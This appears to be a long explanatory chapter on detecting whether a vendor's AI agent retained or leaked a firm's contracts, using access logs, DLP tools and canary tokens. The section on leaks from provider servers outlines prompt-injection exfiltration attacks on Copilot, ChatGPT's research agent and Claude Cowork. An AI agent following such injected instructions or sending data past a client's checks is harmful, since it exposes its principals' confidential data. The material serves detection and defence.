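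The firm should also look at which contracts the agent read. If the 928 contracts are a mixture of cleaning, freight and office supplies, a search or an indexer could easily have picked them up. Reads of every contract with a packaging company and few others would be harder to explain, particularly if the vendor also worked for one of those companies. Reads outside the contract folder would show that the firm had given the agent too much access.

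The timing of reads can also help. A burst of reads before the first draft fits indexing, and reads spread over several days fit an agent that looks things up as it works. Reads after the agent has sent the last renewal are harder to explain, because it no longer needs the data for the task. On S3, the firm would first have to sort the entries by time, because the log files don't list events in order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts*.

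An unfamiliar identity is perhaps the most serious signal. Suppose 900 of the reads used the vendor's credentials but came from a network address and software that the firm had never seen. Someone might have stolen the credentials, or the vendor might have passed them to a subcontractor. Either would mean that the contracts had gone directly to a party the firm didn't choose. The cause could also be harmless, since the address might belong to a proxy, and a vendor that rents cloud servers may change addresses often. The software's name is weak evidence because the program making the request supplies it, so anyone can fake it. The firm can at least ask the vendor whether it uses that address.

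Sometimes the best clue that a vendor has stored data is a missing log entry. Suppose the agent read the packaging contract once, on Monday, and quoted the delivery clause word for word in a draft on Thursday. If the log shows no second read, the vendor probably stored the clause in between, which is normal while the renewals are under way. But if the agent quotes an old clause in January, months after the firm revoked its access, the vendor has probably kept the text past the end of the task. The firm would have to rule out other sources first, such as the packaging supplier, which has its own copy of the contract. The firm would also have to see the quotation, and a vendor that used the clause in work for another client would have no reason to show it.

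## What data-loss-prevention tools catch and miss

An access log records the original read but nothing that happens to the data afterwards. DLP software checks content instead of requests, so it might detect the text of the packaging contract a month later, when someone emails it or pastes it into a chatbot. It can do this only if it recognises the text and is running somewhere the text passes through.

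### How the software recognises sensitive data

*Data loss prevention needs a rethink in the age of AI* (Davison, 2026) lists patterns, rules, classifications and fingerprints as the traditional ways to identify sensitive information. Commercial products usually combine several of them.

A pattern describes the format of the data. Payment card numbers are the standard example, because most have 16 digits and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Software that finds 16 digits in an email can repeat the calculation and ignore numbers that fail. One number in ten passes by chance, so if the firm's 2,000 contracts had 16-digit reference numbers that began like card numbers, about 200 would set off the rule. Patterns also work for login keys, many of which have a fixed format, and some services use patterns to filter credentials out of prompts. They don't work well for a unit price,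 because a number like "0.42" could refer to many other things.

For prices, the firm could use exact matching, which compares outgoing text with a list of the firm's own records. The firm would export supplier names and unit prices from its purchasing system, and the software would store a scrambled version of each value. The software would then raise an alert only when a message contained both a supplier's name and that supplier's price. Few innocent messages contain both, so a match is strong evidence. But the software would miss "42 cents" if the list has "0.42", unless it also converts between formats.

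A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from examples what a contract or a medical record looks like. It can recognise a document it has never seen, but it makes mistakes, and because most messages are harmless, even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. Suppose the firm sends 10,000 messages a day and 20 of them reveal confidential terms. A classifier that catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces about 118 alerts a day, of which about 100 are false. Cloudflare, which sells a DLP service, lets customers mark each result as right or wrong so that the model improves.

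The software can also look for a sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that an employee or a program attaches to a file. This is the easiest check to run, but it works only if the file is labelled correctly. Because the label is attached to the file and not to its text, it normally disappears when the vendor's software converts the packaging contract to plain text, unless that software is built to keep it.

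### Fingerprinting a ten-word sentence

Document fingerprinting seems best suited to the contract folder because the firm can give the software all 2,000 files to compare with outgoing text. The software breaks each document into short, overlapping sequences of, for example, five words and stores a number computed from each sequence. It then does the same with outgoing text and counts how many sequences the two have in common. Products differ in the details.

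The packaging contract might contain the ten-word sentence "The supplier shall deliver all cartons within five working days." It has six overlapping five-word sequences. Someone then changes the fifth word from "all" to "the".

| Words | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The supplier shall deliver all | The supplier shall deliver the |
| 2–6 | supplier shall deliver all cartons | supplier shall deliver the cartons |
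| 3–7 | shall deliver all cartons within | shall deliver the cartons within |
| 4–8 | deliver all cartons within five | deliver the cartons within five |
| 5–9 | all cartons within five working | the cartons within five working |
| 6–10 | cartons within five working days | cartons within five working days |

Only the last sequence survives. A common measure of similarity divides the number of shared sequences by the number of different sequences in the two texts together:

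similarity = 1 / (6 + 6 − 1) = 1/11, or about 9 percent

Nine of the ten words are the same, and the meaning has hardly changed.

A single edit matters much less in a long document. A 3,000-word contract has 2,996 five-word sequences, and changing one word breaks at most five of them, so the similarity stays at 99.7 percent. Fingerprinting is therefore good at catching a whole contract that someone has renamed, converted to PDF or lightly edited. Edits spread through the text reduce the similarity far more. Changing every fifth word leaves no five-word sequence intact, although 80 percent of the words are still the same.

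A short excerpt can have a low similarity score even when it is copied exactly. An email that consists of one 60-word clause from the contract contains 56 of the contract's 2,996 sequences, which gives a similarity below 2 percent. The software can avoid this problem by measuring what share of the email comes from the contract, which in this case is all of it.

Such adjustments don't help detect an agent's ordinary summary. If a manager asks for the delivery terms, the agent might write, "Lead time for cartons is one working week." This shares no five-word sequence with the original, so the similarity is zero, but a rival of the packaging supplier would learn just as much from it. The agent hasn't tried to evade detection, since people use language models to reword text. Matching shorter sequences would catch a little more, but it would also flag other emails about cartons.

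A classifier that judged meaning might do better, if it knew that this supplier's lead time was confidential, but few organisations say they have anything like that. Netskope (2026) reports that 8 percent have controls that evaluate content by its meaning, even when it has been reworded. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Unified Data Security Report* (2026) reports that 9 percent could reliably recognise sensitive data after modification. Netskope promotes both reports and sells data protection, and both figures are respondents' accounts of their tools, not test results. The arithmetic of fingerprints is better evidence that tools miss reworded data.

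### Where the checks happen

Software Analyst's *The Great DLP Reset* describes older DLP as separate controls on laptops and other devices, on networks and on email gateways. Many products now cover cloud services too. Cloudflare's, for example, scans files stored in cloud applications as well as outgoing traffic.

Software on a laptop can check a file as an employee copies it to a USB drive or pastes its text into a browser. A network gateway, a machine that the firm's internet traffic passes through, can check that traffic. Most of it is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt and re-encrypt it. This works only for devices that the firm has set up to trust the gateway. A mail system can check each message and attachment before delivery.

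DLP can also run inside an AI assistant if the assistant's maker builds it in. According to a notice from Microsoft, the company's data-protection product, Purview, can block Copilot prompts that contain sensitive information, stop Copilot from searching the web with such prompts, and exclude labelled files and emails from Copilot's answers.

The vendor's agent passes very few of these points when it renews the packaging contract.

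| Where DLP runs | What it can inspect | What passes it during the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' laptops | Text and files that employees copy, upload or paste | Nothing, unless an employee sends the vendor a file |
| The office network gateway | Traffic to and from the firm's own machines | Nothing if the contracts are in cloud storage, or the download if they are on the firm's own server |
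| The firm's mail system | Messages and attachments | The renewal offer, if the agent sends it from the firm's account |
| The cloud storage service | Stored files, how employees share them and, in some products, requests by apps | The original contract and perhaps the agent's request for it |
| The firm's own AI assistant | Prompts, and the files used to answer them | Nothing, because the vendor's agent is separate software |

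### Why a permitted agent gets through

The agent breaks no rule by reading the contracts. DLP tools are meant to stop unauthorised transfers, and the firm authorised this one. If the storage service had a rule against outside apps opening confidential contracts, the firm would have to exempt the vendor before the renewals could start. The exemption would probably cover the whole folder, as the agent's access does.

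Gartner analyst Andrew Bales explains in IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* that data-loss-prevention (DLP) tools developed around a person who downloads information and then shares it with someone outside. An agent connects to the data source directly, so there is no separate step where an employee sends out a contract, which is when older DLP would have checked it.

A survey for the security company BlackFog suggests that companies' approval of AI tools often fails to prevent those tools from exposing sensitive data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too*, 47 percent of respondents said an AI tool had exposed sensitive data at their organisation, and 77 percent of those incidents involved a tool the company had approved. Sapio Research questioned 400 security decision-makers in Britain and the US, at companies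 with more than 500 employees, according to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*. The survey covers employees typing into an approved chatbot as well as agents, so it can't show how often a vendor's agent caused the exposure.

DLP tools can also miss a copy because of the route it takes. If the contracts are in Google Drive, the packaging contract goes from Google's servers to the vendor's and then perhaps to a model provider. The firm owns no machine along that route, so it has nowhere to install an inspection tool. Gidi Cohen makes a similar point in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents are moving sensitive data. Do you know where?* He says that agents run across many companies' platforms, and that older DLP tools were never designed to follow data through a chain of models, search indexes and outside tools. His company, Bonfy.AI, sells protection for agents' data, so he has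 a commercial interest in the claim, but his description fits a firm that uses a vendor's agent.

Even when some of the data passes through a checkpoint, it may have changed too much to match. The agent could put the packaging supplier's name in one request and its unit price in the next. An exact-match rule that needs both in the same message would miss them, even though neither the agent nor the vendor tried to hide anything.

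DLP can help the firm most in its mail system. If the agent sends the renewal offers from the firm's account, the firm can check each one. For example, a rule that the haulier's rates may go only to the haulier could block an email quoting those rates to the packaging supplier. The alert would prove that the rates were about to go to the wrong address. It would also suggest that the vendor's software had both suppliers' data when it wrote the draft, but it wouldn't show whether the vendor kept either contract afterwards.

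A month without alerts means only that nothing matching the rules passed through the points the firm was monitoring. The vendor's copies wouldn't pass through those points, so the firm should expect no alerts whether the vendor is honest or selling the firm's price lists. The lack of alerts therefore leaves the firm's 30 percent estimate unchanged.

### When Copilot ignored the rules

A client that uses Microsoft Copilot can set DLP rules inside the assistant, which seems to put it in a better position. But the client relies on Microsoft's software to apply those rules, and the software failed to do so in early 2026.

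In a notice quoted by Windows Central, Microsoft confirmed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails despite their sensitivity labels and the customer's configured DLP policy. Microsoft attributed the fault to a code issue that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported it on 21 January, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) noted that sent mail presumably includes whole threads, with the incoming messages being answered.

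Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, but TechRepublic reported that the work was still incomplete in mid-February. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft had not disclosed how many users or organisations were affected, but it had classed the incident as an advisory, a label usually given to limited incidents.

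In a statement in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The affected emails were ones the user had written, so the fault didn't leak them to outsiders, though some coverage implied it did. But the data-loss-prevention rule still failed for customers who wrote it to keep confidential mail away from an AI model.

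The fault also shows that an absence of DLP alerts proves little. Even if the firm had labelled its emails to the packaging supplier, Copilot could still have summarised them for the buyer who wrote them. The firm could hardly have relied on an alert, because the check that should have blocked the emails had failed. Copilot's audit records would have been a better place to look.

### Leaks that start on a provider's servers

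In the Copilot fault, the data stayed with people who could already read it. Security researchers have also found ways for outsiders to get data out of AI assistants, mostly through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page that the assistant will read. Whether the client can notice the leak depends largely on which machine sends the data.

ShadowLeak, an attack researchers demonstrated in 2025 on ChatGPT's research agent, is the clearest case of a leak that DLP misses. OpenAI's servers sent the data out, so nothing crossed the client's laptops or network for DLP to inspect. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot from the same year, also began with an email and needed no click from the user. Copilot gathered the data inside Microsoft's cloud, where the client's gateway couldn't inspect it.

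Other attacks leave some traffic on the client's side, but it may not contain anything that DLP would recognise. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects these attacks on his blog, describes one against Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email its user without approval. An attacker's hidden instructions could make the agent send the user a message containing an image from an outside server. When the user opened the message, the request for the image could send that server a download link for a OneDrive file. The attacker could then use the link to download the file without logging in.

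If the file had been the packaging contract, the client's mail system would have handled a message from an employee to themselves. The client's gateway could have inspected the image request, but the request contained a web address and none of the contract's text. The contract would have gone directly from Microsoft's servers to the attacker. A fingerprint rule would have had nothing to match at any of these steps, though OneDrive's access log might have recorded the download.

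Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent, limited outgoing connections to approved domains, which included Anthropic's own API. Willison explains that the security company PromptArmor had the agent upload files there with an attacker's API key, so that the attacker could retrieve them later. A client's filter that checked only destinations would have treated the upload as ordinary traffic to Anthropic. To catch it, the filter would have had to decrypt the traffic and either recognise the files or detect that the key belonged to someone else.

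New flaws of this kind keep appearing. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes one that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes using specially made links. The security company Varonis found the flaw, and Microsoft patched it. These cases show that such leaks are possible, but not how often attackers outside a laboratory have succeeded.

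### What the surveys say about DLP in use

*DLP in the AI Era* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals in October. Among respondents whose organisations had lost data, 16 percent said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew described the 16 percent as a share of all detections, which would be a much broader claim. IT Brew also reported that DLP caught just over a third of incidents after the data had gone.

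The 16 percent comes from asking people who had lost data about their worst incident, so it doesn't measure DLP's overall success rate. If a company's software stopped 99 uploads and missed one, the missed upload would probably be its most significant incident, and the company would count as a failure. The survey's sponsor, Jazz, also has an interest in a low number, since it sells a replacement for what it calls DLP's broken "rule-based framework".

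Only 29 percent of the survey's respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data their organisation had sent to generative AI tools. Much of that data comes from employees at their own computers, where DLP is most likely to be able to inspect it. A client that can't produce this report for its own staff is unlikely to know what a vendor's agent has sent to a model provider.

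Other surveys had similar results. In BlackFog's survey, only 48 percent of respondents could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, and 56 percent said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) covers a Palo Alto Networks report in which 70 percent of organisations could not map how sensitive data moves across AI systems. The companies behind these surveys all sell security products and define the problem differently, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, many security staff admitted to gaps in their knowledge, even though most people have some reason to make their own department look good.

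### Where DLP still helps

DLP was built to catch careless employees and bulk transfers, and it still helps with both. ITWeb Brainstorm (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler counted 410 million DLP violations involving ChatGPT in one year, almost double the year before. A violation is a match with a rule, not necessarily a leak, and wider use of ChatGPT alone would raise the count. But even if most of the matches were trivial, the tools were finding a lot of text that employers didn't want in a chatbot.

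In a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey reported by IT Brew, 32 percent of people who use AI at work said they had shared sensitive information with an AI tool without their employer's knowledge. If one of the firm's buyers uploaded the whole contract folder to a personal account, the files' fingerprints would match almost perfectly, and software on the laptop could stop the upload. Hillary Baron of the Cloud Security Alliance told IT Brew that DLP is "more relevant than ever" because data now has more ways to leave.

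Vendors have also started to build DLP for agents. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* describes a product from Bedrock Data, a company unrelated to AWS's Bedrock service. The product infers what the user wanted done and compares the agent's actions with that purpose and with the organisation's policy. It can send an alert, mask data or block the action. It also reviews the session as a whole, which is meant to catch an agent that collects a name, a birth date and a diagnosis in separate steps. This would address data that leaves in parts, and it might also flag an agent that opened 940 contracts to renew 12.

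Help Net Security's *Cyberhaven launches Agentic Data Security to track and control AI data use* describes a product that records an agent's prompts, tool calls, file reads and responses, and traces where data goes next. Bonfy.AI offers a service that an agent can query before sending content, to check whether it is safe to share with that recipient. The service logs each check but can't check a transfer the agent never queries it about.

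These are the vendors' own descriptions, and they give no catch rates or results from independent tests. The products also need access to the agent. Bedrock Data's product can run as a hook, a point where the agent's software calls another program before continuing. It can also run in a gateway between the agent and the model, or in the environment that runs the agent. A firm that used Claude Code on its own computers to renew its contracts could install such a hook. If the firm used a vendor's agent instead, only that vendor could install one.

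The firm could instead require the vendor's agent to access the contract folder through the firm's own gateway. The gateway could release 12 contracts in full and mask the prices in the others, or stop after 50 reads until an employee approves more. The vendor would still receive the packaging contract in full. Bales recommends similar controls nearer to the data, such as limiting which environments people and AI systems can reach.

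A larger client might persuade the vendor to install one of the new products and share its records. The records could reveal that an agent sent a contract to the wrong tool, which an honest vendor would also want to know. They would be much weaker evidence against a dishonest vendor, which could copy the contracts to a machine that wasn't running the product.

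## How canary tokens work and what an alert or silence proves

A canary token travels inside the copied data, so it can work on machines where the firm can't install DLP software. If somebody later uses the token, for example by opening a web address in the packaging contract, their machine contacts a server run by the firm or its token supplier. The firm can therefore learn about a copy on a machine it didn't know about, but not about a copy that sits unused on a disk.

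### What sets off each type

| Type | What sets it off | Example in the contract folder |
|---|---|---|
| Web address or host name | A person or program looks it up | A link to "current carton specifications" in an annex |
| Login key | Someone tries it | A key for an ordering system |
| Document that calls home | Someone opens it in software that loads remote content | A Word version of a contract with a remote picture in the footer |
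| Invented customer with a private mailbox | Someone writes to the address | An extra name in a list of delivery contacts |
| Decoy file | Someone opens it, and the access log records this | A contract with a supplier that doesn't exist |
| Passive mark | Someone finds the marked text | An unusual phrase in a delivery clause |

Many firms get their tokens from Thinkst, a security company that runs a free service called Canarytokens. Thinkst's *Getting Started* describes the typical token as a unique web address or host name. The end of the address can be almost anything, so the same token can appear to lead to a picture, a Word file or a password list. A firm using the token can make it look like something a contract would normally refer to.

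A token that uses only a host name (the part of a web address that identifies the server) is easier to trigger than one that uses a full web address. Before a program can open a page, it has to look up the server in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. According to Thinkst's *What are Canarytokens?*, this lookup alone triggers a DNS token, even if the machine can't open web pages. A web-address token is triggered only if the program then connects to the server, but that connection gives the firm the machine's public network address, while a DNS alert often reveals only the directory server that forwarded the lookup.

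Triggering a planted login key takes a more deliberate step, because someone has to try to use it. The AWS key that Thinkst supplies belongs to an account Thinkst controls, so it gives no access to the client's systems or data, and any attempt to use it raises an alert. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes an intrusion in which an attacker tested a planted AWS key. The company got an alert and contained the intrusion within minutes. But that attacker was looking for keys, and a vendor that breaks its promise by leaving 12 contracts in a search index has no reason to try one.

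The mailbox is an old technique from direct marketing. *Data Leakage Detection* (Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina, 2011) describes a company that sells a mailing list for one use and includes some of its own addresses, so that it receives a copy of every mailing the buyer sends. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) suggests putting invented internal addresses in a company's content-management system and watching for spam. An invented delivery contact in the packaging contract would reveal a copy only if someone used the contract to find people to write to.

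A decoy file works differently because the alert comes from the firm's own access log at the original read. This alert is reliable because it doesn't depend on the vendor's later actions, but it also provides no evidence of them.

Passive marks send no alert, so somebody has to find the text and check it. The mark can be an odd phrase that the firm searches for from time to time, or it can be invisible. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary spaces with look-alikes, inserted zero-width characters, and swapped Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic or Greek ones. The pattern of changes forms a code that identifies the file.

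These codes survived ordinary handling and routine text clean-up in all of their tests. For decoys written from scratch, Raz and colleagues also hid a code in a language model's choice of words. The combined version still worked 97 percent of the time after changes meant to destroy it, but a bad combination of methods cut this to zero. They want AI services to check incoming text for such codes before a model reads it, which could catch the packaging contract on its way into a chatbot. This only works with services that agree to run the check. To detect text that has already gone into a model's training data, researchers can compare a planted phrase with similar phrases that nobody planted.

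### Why a document that calls home often stays silent

Black Hills Information Security's *Bugging Microsoft Files* explains how to make a Word document contact a web server when someone opens it. A field in the document tells Word to fetch a picture from the server, and the picture's address includes an ID for that document. The header or footer is the best place for the field, since people are less likely to delete it there by accident. Word's request for the picture is the alert.

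So the alert works only if Word or other software fetches the picture. Thinkst's Word version triggers when someone opens the file in Microsoft Office on Windows or a Mac, according to Thinkst's *MS Word Token*, and its PDF version needs Acrobat Reader. Windows also heavily restricts Office files from the internet, and Thinkst tells customers to unblock a downloaded token by hand because it may not work otherwise. A subcontractor who received the packaging contract by email and opened it in Word's restricted mode might not trigger the alert.

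An AI service usually reads a file without requesting the remote picture. A Word file is a compressed package that stores the words in one part and the picture's address in another, and the service's software extracts the words and passes them to the model. Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?* states that Claude extracts only text from documents other than PDFs. LibreChat's *Upload as Text* describes similar behaviour in an open-source chat program, whose built-in parser reads only a document's text layer.

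Some AI services process PDFs more fully than other files, but this probably doesn't make a canary token more likely to trigger. Anthropic says its API converts each page of a PDF into an image so that its models can process the page visually as well as read its text, for PDFs of up to 100 pages. OpenAI's services have moved in the same direction. In June 2026, OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* still stated that most plans extracted the text from a document and discarded any images, while OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* now describes ChatGPT reading charts and diagrams in PDFs. But those pictures are already in the file, so reading them doesn't require a remote request. A converter could in principle load remote content too, but it has no need to, and a careful service would block it for security reasons.

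When the vendor's agent reads a contract containing a canary token, the firm should expect no alert, whether or not the vendor is honest. The token is better suited to catching a person, such as a rival's employee who receives the original file and opens it in Word. A web address printed in the contract survives text extraction, but the model receives it only as text, and someone still has to open it. The firm can test this by uploading a marked contract to its own account with the same AI service and seeing which tokens trigger alerts.

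### One token for each recipient and delivery

Thinkst advises customers to put each token in only one place. If the packaging contract went to the renewal vendor in September, to an auditor in October and to the vendor again in November, the firm would need three versions, each with a different token. If all three shared one token, an alert in the spring would show that a copy existed, but not who had received it or when. For its own setting, Grafana Labs recommends using both tokens shared across the organisation, to detect any break-in, and separate tokens for each code repository, to locate the entry point.

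Using different tokens for each vendor and renewal round takes some preparation when the agent reads from a shared folder, because everyone with access gets the same file. The simplest solution is to copy the folder for each vendor and round, plant that round's tokens in the copy, and give the agent access only to that copy. The signed originals stay unaltered.

The firm also needs a register of the tokens it planted. Thinkst warns customers against labels like "test", because an alert with that label is useless a year later. A useful entry gives the token, its type, the file, the recipient, the delivery date and the date when the vendor's access ended. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*, which covers planting tokens to test AI agents, adds expiry dates so that nobody forgets a live token. It also describes sharing only a hash of each token, which is a number computed from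 the token. Nobody can practically recover a long random token from its hash, but an outside investigator with the hashes could recognise a leaked token without having been given any tokens. The register belongs where the agent can't read it, since an agent that indexed it would have a list of all the tokens.

Tokens must also be too random for anyone to guess, or an alert could come from a stranger trying addresses. A token of 128 random bits has this many possible values:

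2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

Suppose the firm had a million live tokens and someone tried a billion addresses a second for 100 years. They would make about 3.2 × 10^18 guesses. The chance of hitting any of the tokens would be about

(3.2 × 10^18 × 10^6) / (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 10^−14

or one in 100 trillion. By contrast, a six-digit contract number has only a million possible values, and the same person would try them all in a thousandth of a second. The identifying string in Thinkst's sample address has 25 characters. If each one is a random choice from 26 letters and ten digits, the string carries about 129 bits.

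An invented customer's email address can't contain that much randomness and still look like a person's. Spammers guess common names, so the firm could set up a second mailbox with a similar style of address and never put that address anywhere. If both mailboxes receive the same advertisement, the sender was probably guessing.

A token also shouldn't stand out. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* warns that researchers have catalogued signs that identify tokens hosted by Thinkst, and recommends that clients who expect a sophisticated opponent host their own. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that generic content is the bigger giveaway. Weinberg's program fills decoy keys and configuration files with an organisation's own service names and domains, which raised a "believability" score from 0.58 to 0.78. The advice is sensible, but the score is weak evidence for it because no person judged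 the decoys. A set of rules produced every part of the score, including the part called human acceptance, and those rules reward the organisation-specific terms that the program inserts.

### Where to plant them

Tokens inside the 12 contracts due for renewal test for retention and onward transfer, so they must be types that respond when the text is used later, such as web addresses, mailboxes and keys. If a token from the September delivery is used in March, after the vendor's access has ended and its deletion deadline has passed, then a copy still existed after the task ended.

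Decoy files among the other 1,988 contracts test whether the agent reads more than it needs. The access log already shows over-reading of real files. A decoy adds an immediate alert and settles most disputes about whether the agent needed the file, because the supplier is invented. The spreadsheet of expiry dates should list the decoy with a date some years away. If the decoy were missing from it, a careful agent might open the file to find out why.

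Decoys are also useful when the log doesn't list what the agent read, as with a database that records only the number of rows returned. Suppose the firm adds 20 decoys and can detect when the agent opens one or when someone later uses one. An agent that opened a random 5 percent of the contracts it didn't need would have about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of missing all 20. If it opened 47 percent, roughly the share in the earlier example, it would almost certainly open several. Real agents don't read at random, and one that searched for "price adjustment" would open only the decoys that contain those words. The decoys should therefore resemble the full range of contracts in the folder, not just those that look most valuable.

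### Naming the likeliest source

Sometimes no token responds, but the data itself turns up. Suppose a rival of the firm knows the prices in four of its contracts. The renewal vendor had received all four, and an auditor had received three of them. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina's guilt model estimates how likely it is that each recipient leaked something. (They call the recipients "agents", but the paper isn't about AI.)

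The model assumes that each leaked record came either from one of the recipients who had it, with equal probability, or from somewhere else. It also assumes that the source of one record is independent of the source of the others. For each recipient,

P(leaked something) = 1 − the product of (1 − (1 − p)/n) over the leaked records it had received

where n is the number of recipients who had a record and p is the chance that the rival got it another way. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina suggest estimating p by experiment. If the records are email addresses, for example, the owner can ask someone with similar resources to find the addresses of 100 people and count the successes.

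Let p be 20 percent, because each supplier knows its own prices and could have disclosed them. Each of the three shared contracts went to two recipients, so each contract contributes 0.8/2 = 0.4. The auditor's probability is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. The vendor also had a contract that the auditor didn't, which contributes 0.8, so the vendor's probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6³, or 96 percent.

The model ranks the vendor as the more likely source, which seems right, but 78 percent is too high for the auditor. The model assumes that each record leaks separately, which gives the auditor three chances to be guilty. If one party had leaked all four contracts together, it could only have been the vendor. Whole folders probably leak more often than single records, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

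Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina use the model mainly to decide how to hand out data. They try to keep the overlap between recipients small and add fake records where the work allows it. A fake contract that only the vendor received has n = 1, and p is close to zero because no real supplier could have disclosed it. If the rival has that contract, the probability that the vendor leaked it is close to 100 percent.

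But "guilty" in this model only means that the data came through that recipient. The firm couldn't tell whether the vendor sold the data, a thief broke into the vendor's systems, or the vendor's model provider leaked it. The firm also held the fake contract. If one of its own employees copied the vendor's folder, p isn't close to zero, so the firm should check its own log for other readers before it accuses anyone.

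### What silence proves

Suppose the firm plants 50 tokens, about four in each of the 12 contracts. If the vendor keeps a copy, each token has a 2 percent chance that someone will use it during the following year, and these chances are independent. (The 2 percent is invented, though controlled experiments have measured how often people and AI agents take the bait.) The probability of at least one alert is

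1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

In the earlier group of 100 vendors, 30 keep a copy. About 19 of these would set off an alert within a year, and the other 11 would not. If there are no false alarms, the 70 honest vendors would not set one off either. After a year without an alert, the firm's vendor is therefore one of 81, of whom 11 have a copy, so the estimated chance that it has a copy falls from 30 to about 14 percent.

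That is a real improvement on the access log, which left the estimate at 30 percent. But the size of the improvement depends on what copiers do with the data. Suppose 15 of the 30 vendors that copy never use anything they keep, perhaps because the contracts are in a backup that nobody opens. Those 15 can't set off an alert, and about five or six of the other 15 stay silent by chance, so the estimate falls only to about 23 percent. If no copier would ever use a token, silence is equally likely from every vendor and the estimate stays at 30 percent.

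| If the vendor keeps a copy | Chance of an alert | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 50 tokens has an independent 2 percent chance of use | 64% | 14% |
| The same, but half of copiers never use anything | 32% | 23% |
| All 50 tokens are used together or not at all, with a 2 percent chance | 2% | just under 30% |
| Copiers never use anything | 0% | 30% |

The third row shows why the assumption of independence matters. In the extreme case, the tokens all trigger or fail together, and 50 are no better than one. A vendor that stores the contracts as text in a search index treats them all alike, so its software probably checks either every link or none. All 50 tokens would also stay silent if a firewall blocked the token server, or if the vendor recognised one token and removed the rest.

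Real cases probably fall between the first row and the third. Adding another 50 web addresses wouldn't help much, but a mixture of addresses, mailboxes, keys and passive marks is less likely to fail all at once. It also helps to plant tokens on several occasions. A 2026 field test did this by planting secrets in about two million prompts to AI services.

### False alarms

The calculation so far assumes that honest vendors never set off an alert, which is unrealistic. If 10 percent of the 70 honest vendors set off alerts that the firm can't explain, there would be 7 such alerts, plus 19 from vendors with a copy. An alert would then raise the estimated chance that a vendor has a copy from 30 percent to 73 percent. If half of the honest vendors set off such alerts, there would be 35 from them and still 19 from vendors with a copy, so an alert would raise the estimate only to about 35 percent.

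*Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* calls web addresses the noisiest tokens because people click on links, while indexers and automated build systems fetch any address they come across. Chat programs also fetch links so they can show a preview. Bellingcat's *How To Blow Your Online Cover With URL Previews* (2019) tested several services and found that Slack did this under the name "Slackbot-LinkExpanding". An employee who pasted a clause containing a token address into Slack to ask a colleague about it could set off the token without either of them clicking the link.

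Security software also opens links to check whether they are dangerous. *Microsoft Office 365*, a university help page from UW-River Falls, describes how Microsoft's Safe Links rewrites the links in an email and analyses the site when the reader clicks one. If the agent copied a token into a renewal offer, the supplier's mail system might trigger the alert.

Other types of token also produce false alarms. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that GitHub, which hosts software code, searches customers' files for login keys and tests any it finds. WildFire, a malware-analysis service from Palo Alto Networks, opens Word and Excel files that contain macros (small embedded programs) on an isolated machine. Thinkst recognises many of these scanners and adds a comment to the alert. Thinkst's *Incidents* lists comments for Microsoft Defender, McAfee, Avast and several others.

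A decoy file in cloud storage can also raise false alarms, because storage services routinely scan documents. Thinkst offers a token for Amazon's storage that is designed to ignore this background activity. The risk of false alarms also depends on what triggers an alert. Microsoft's security software lets companies set up decoy user accounts. In the 2023 forum thread *Honeytoken alerts FP*, an administrator complained that the software had begun to raise alerts when a program merely looked up a decoy account. Vulnerability scanners do this all the time. False alarms had been unlikely under the older rule, which required an attempt to log in.

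With a delegated agent, the most common false alarms may come from the agent doing its job. If an annex gives an address for current carton specifications, a good agent will open it before drafting new terms. The firm should expect some alerts from the 12 contracts during the renewals. These alerts would prove only that the agent read the text.

The source of an alert, its delay after the delivery and any repetition usually help to sort these cases. Here is how the firm might read four alerts from the token in the packaging contract:

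| Alert | Likely explanation | What it suggests about copying |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds after the access log shows a read, from the vendor's network | The agent followed the link as part of its task | Only the permitted processing |
| Two minutes after the agent emails the renewal offer, from a mail-security company | The supplier's link scanner | The agent put the token in its email |
| Every night for a week in February, from the vendor's network | An indexer working through stored text | The vendor still has the text |
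| Once in March, from an unfamiliar network and an ordinary browser | A person read the contract and clicked | A copy outlasted the task and may have reached an outsider |

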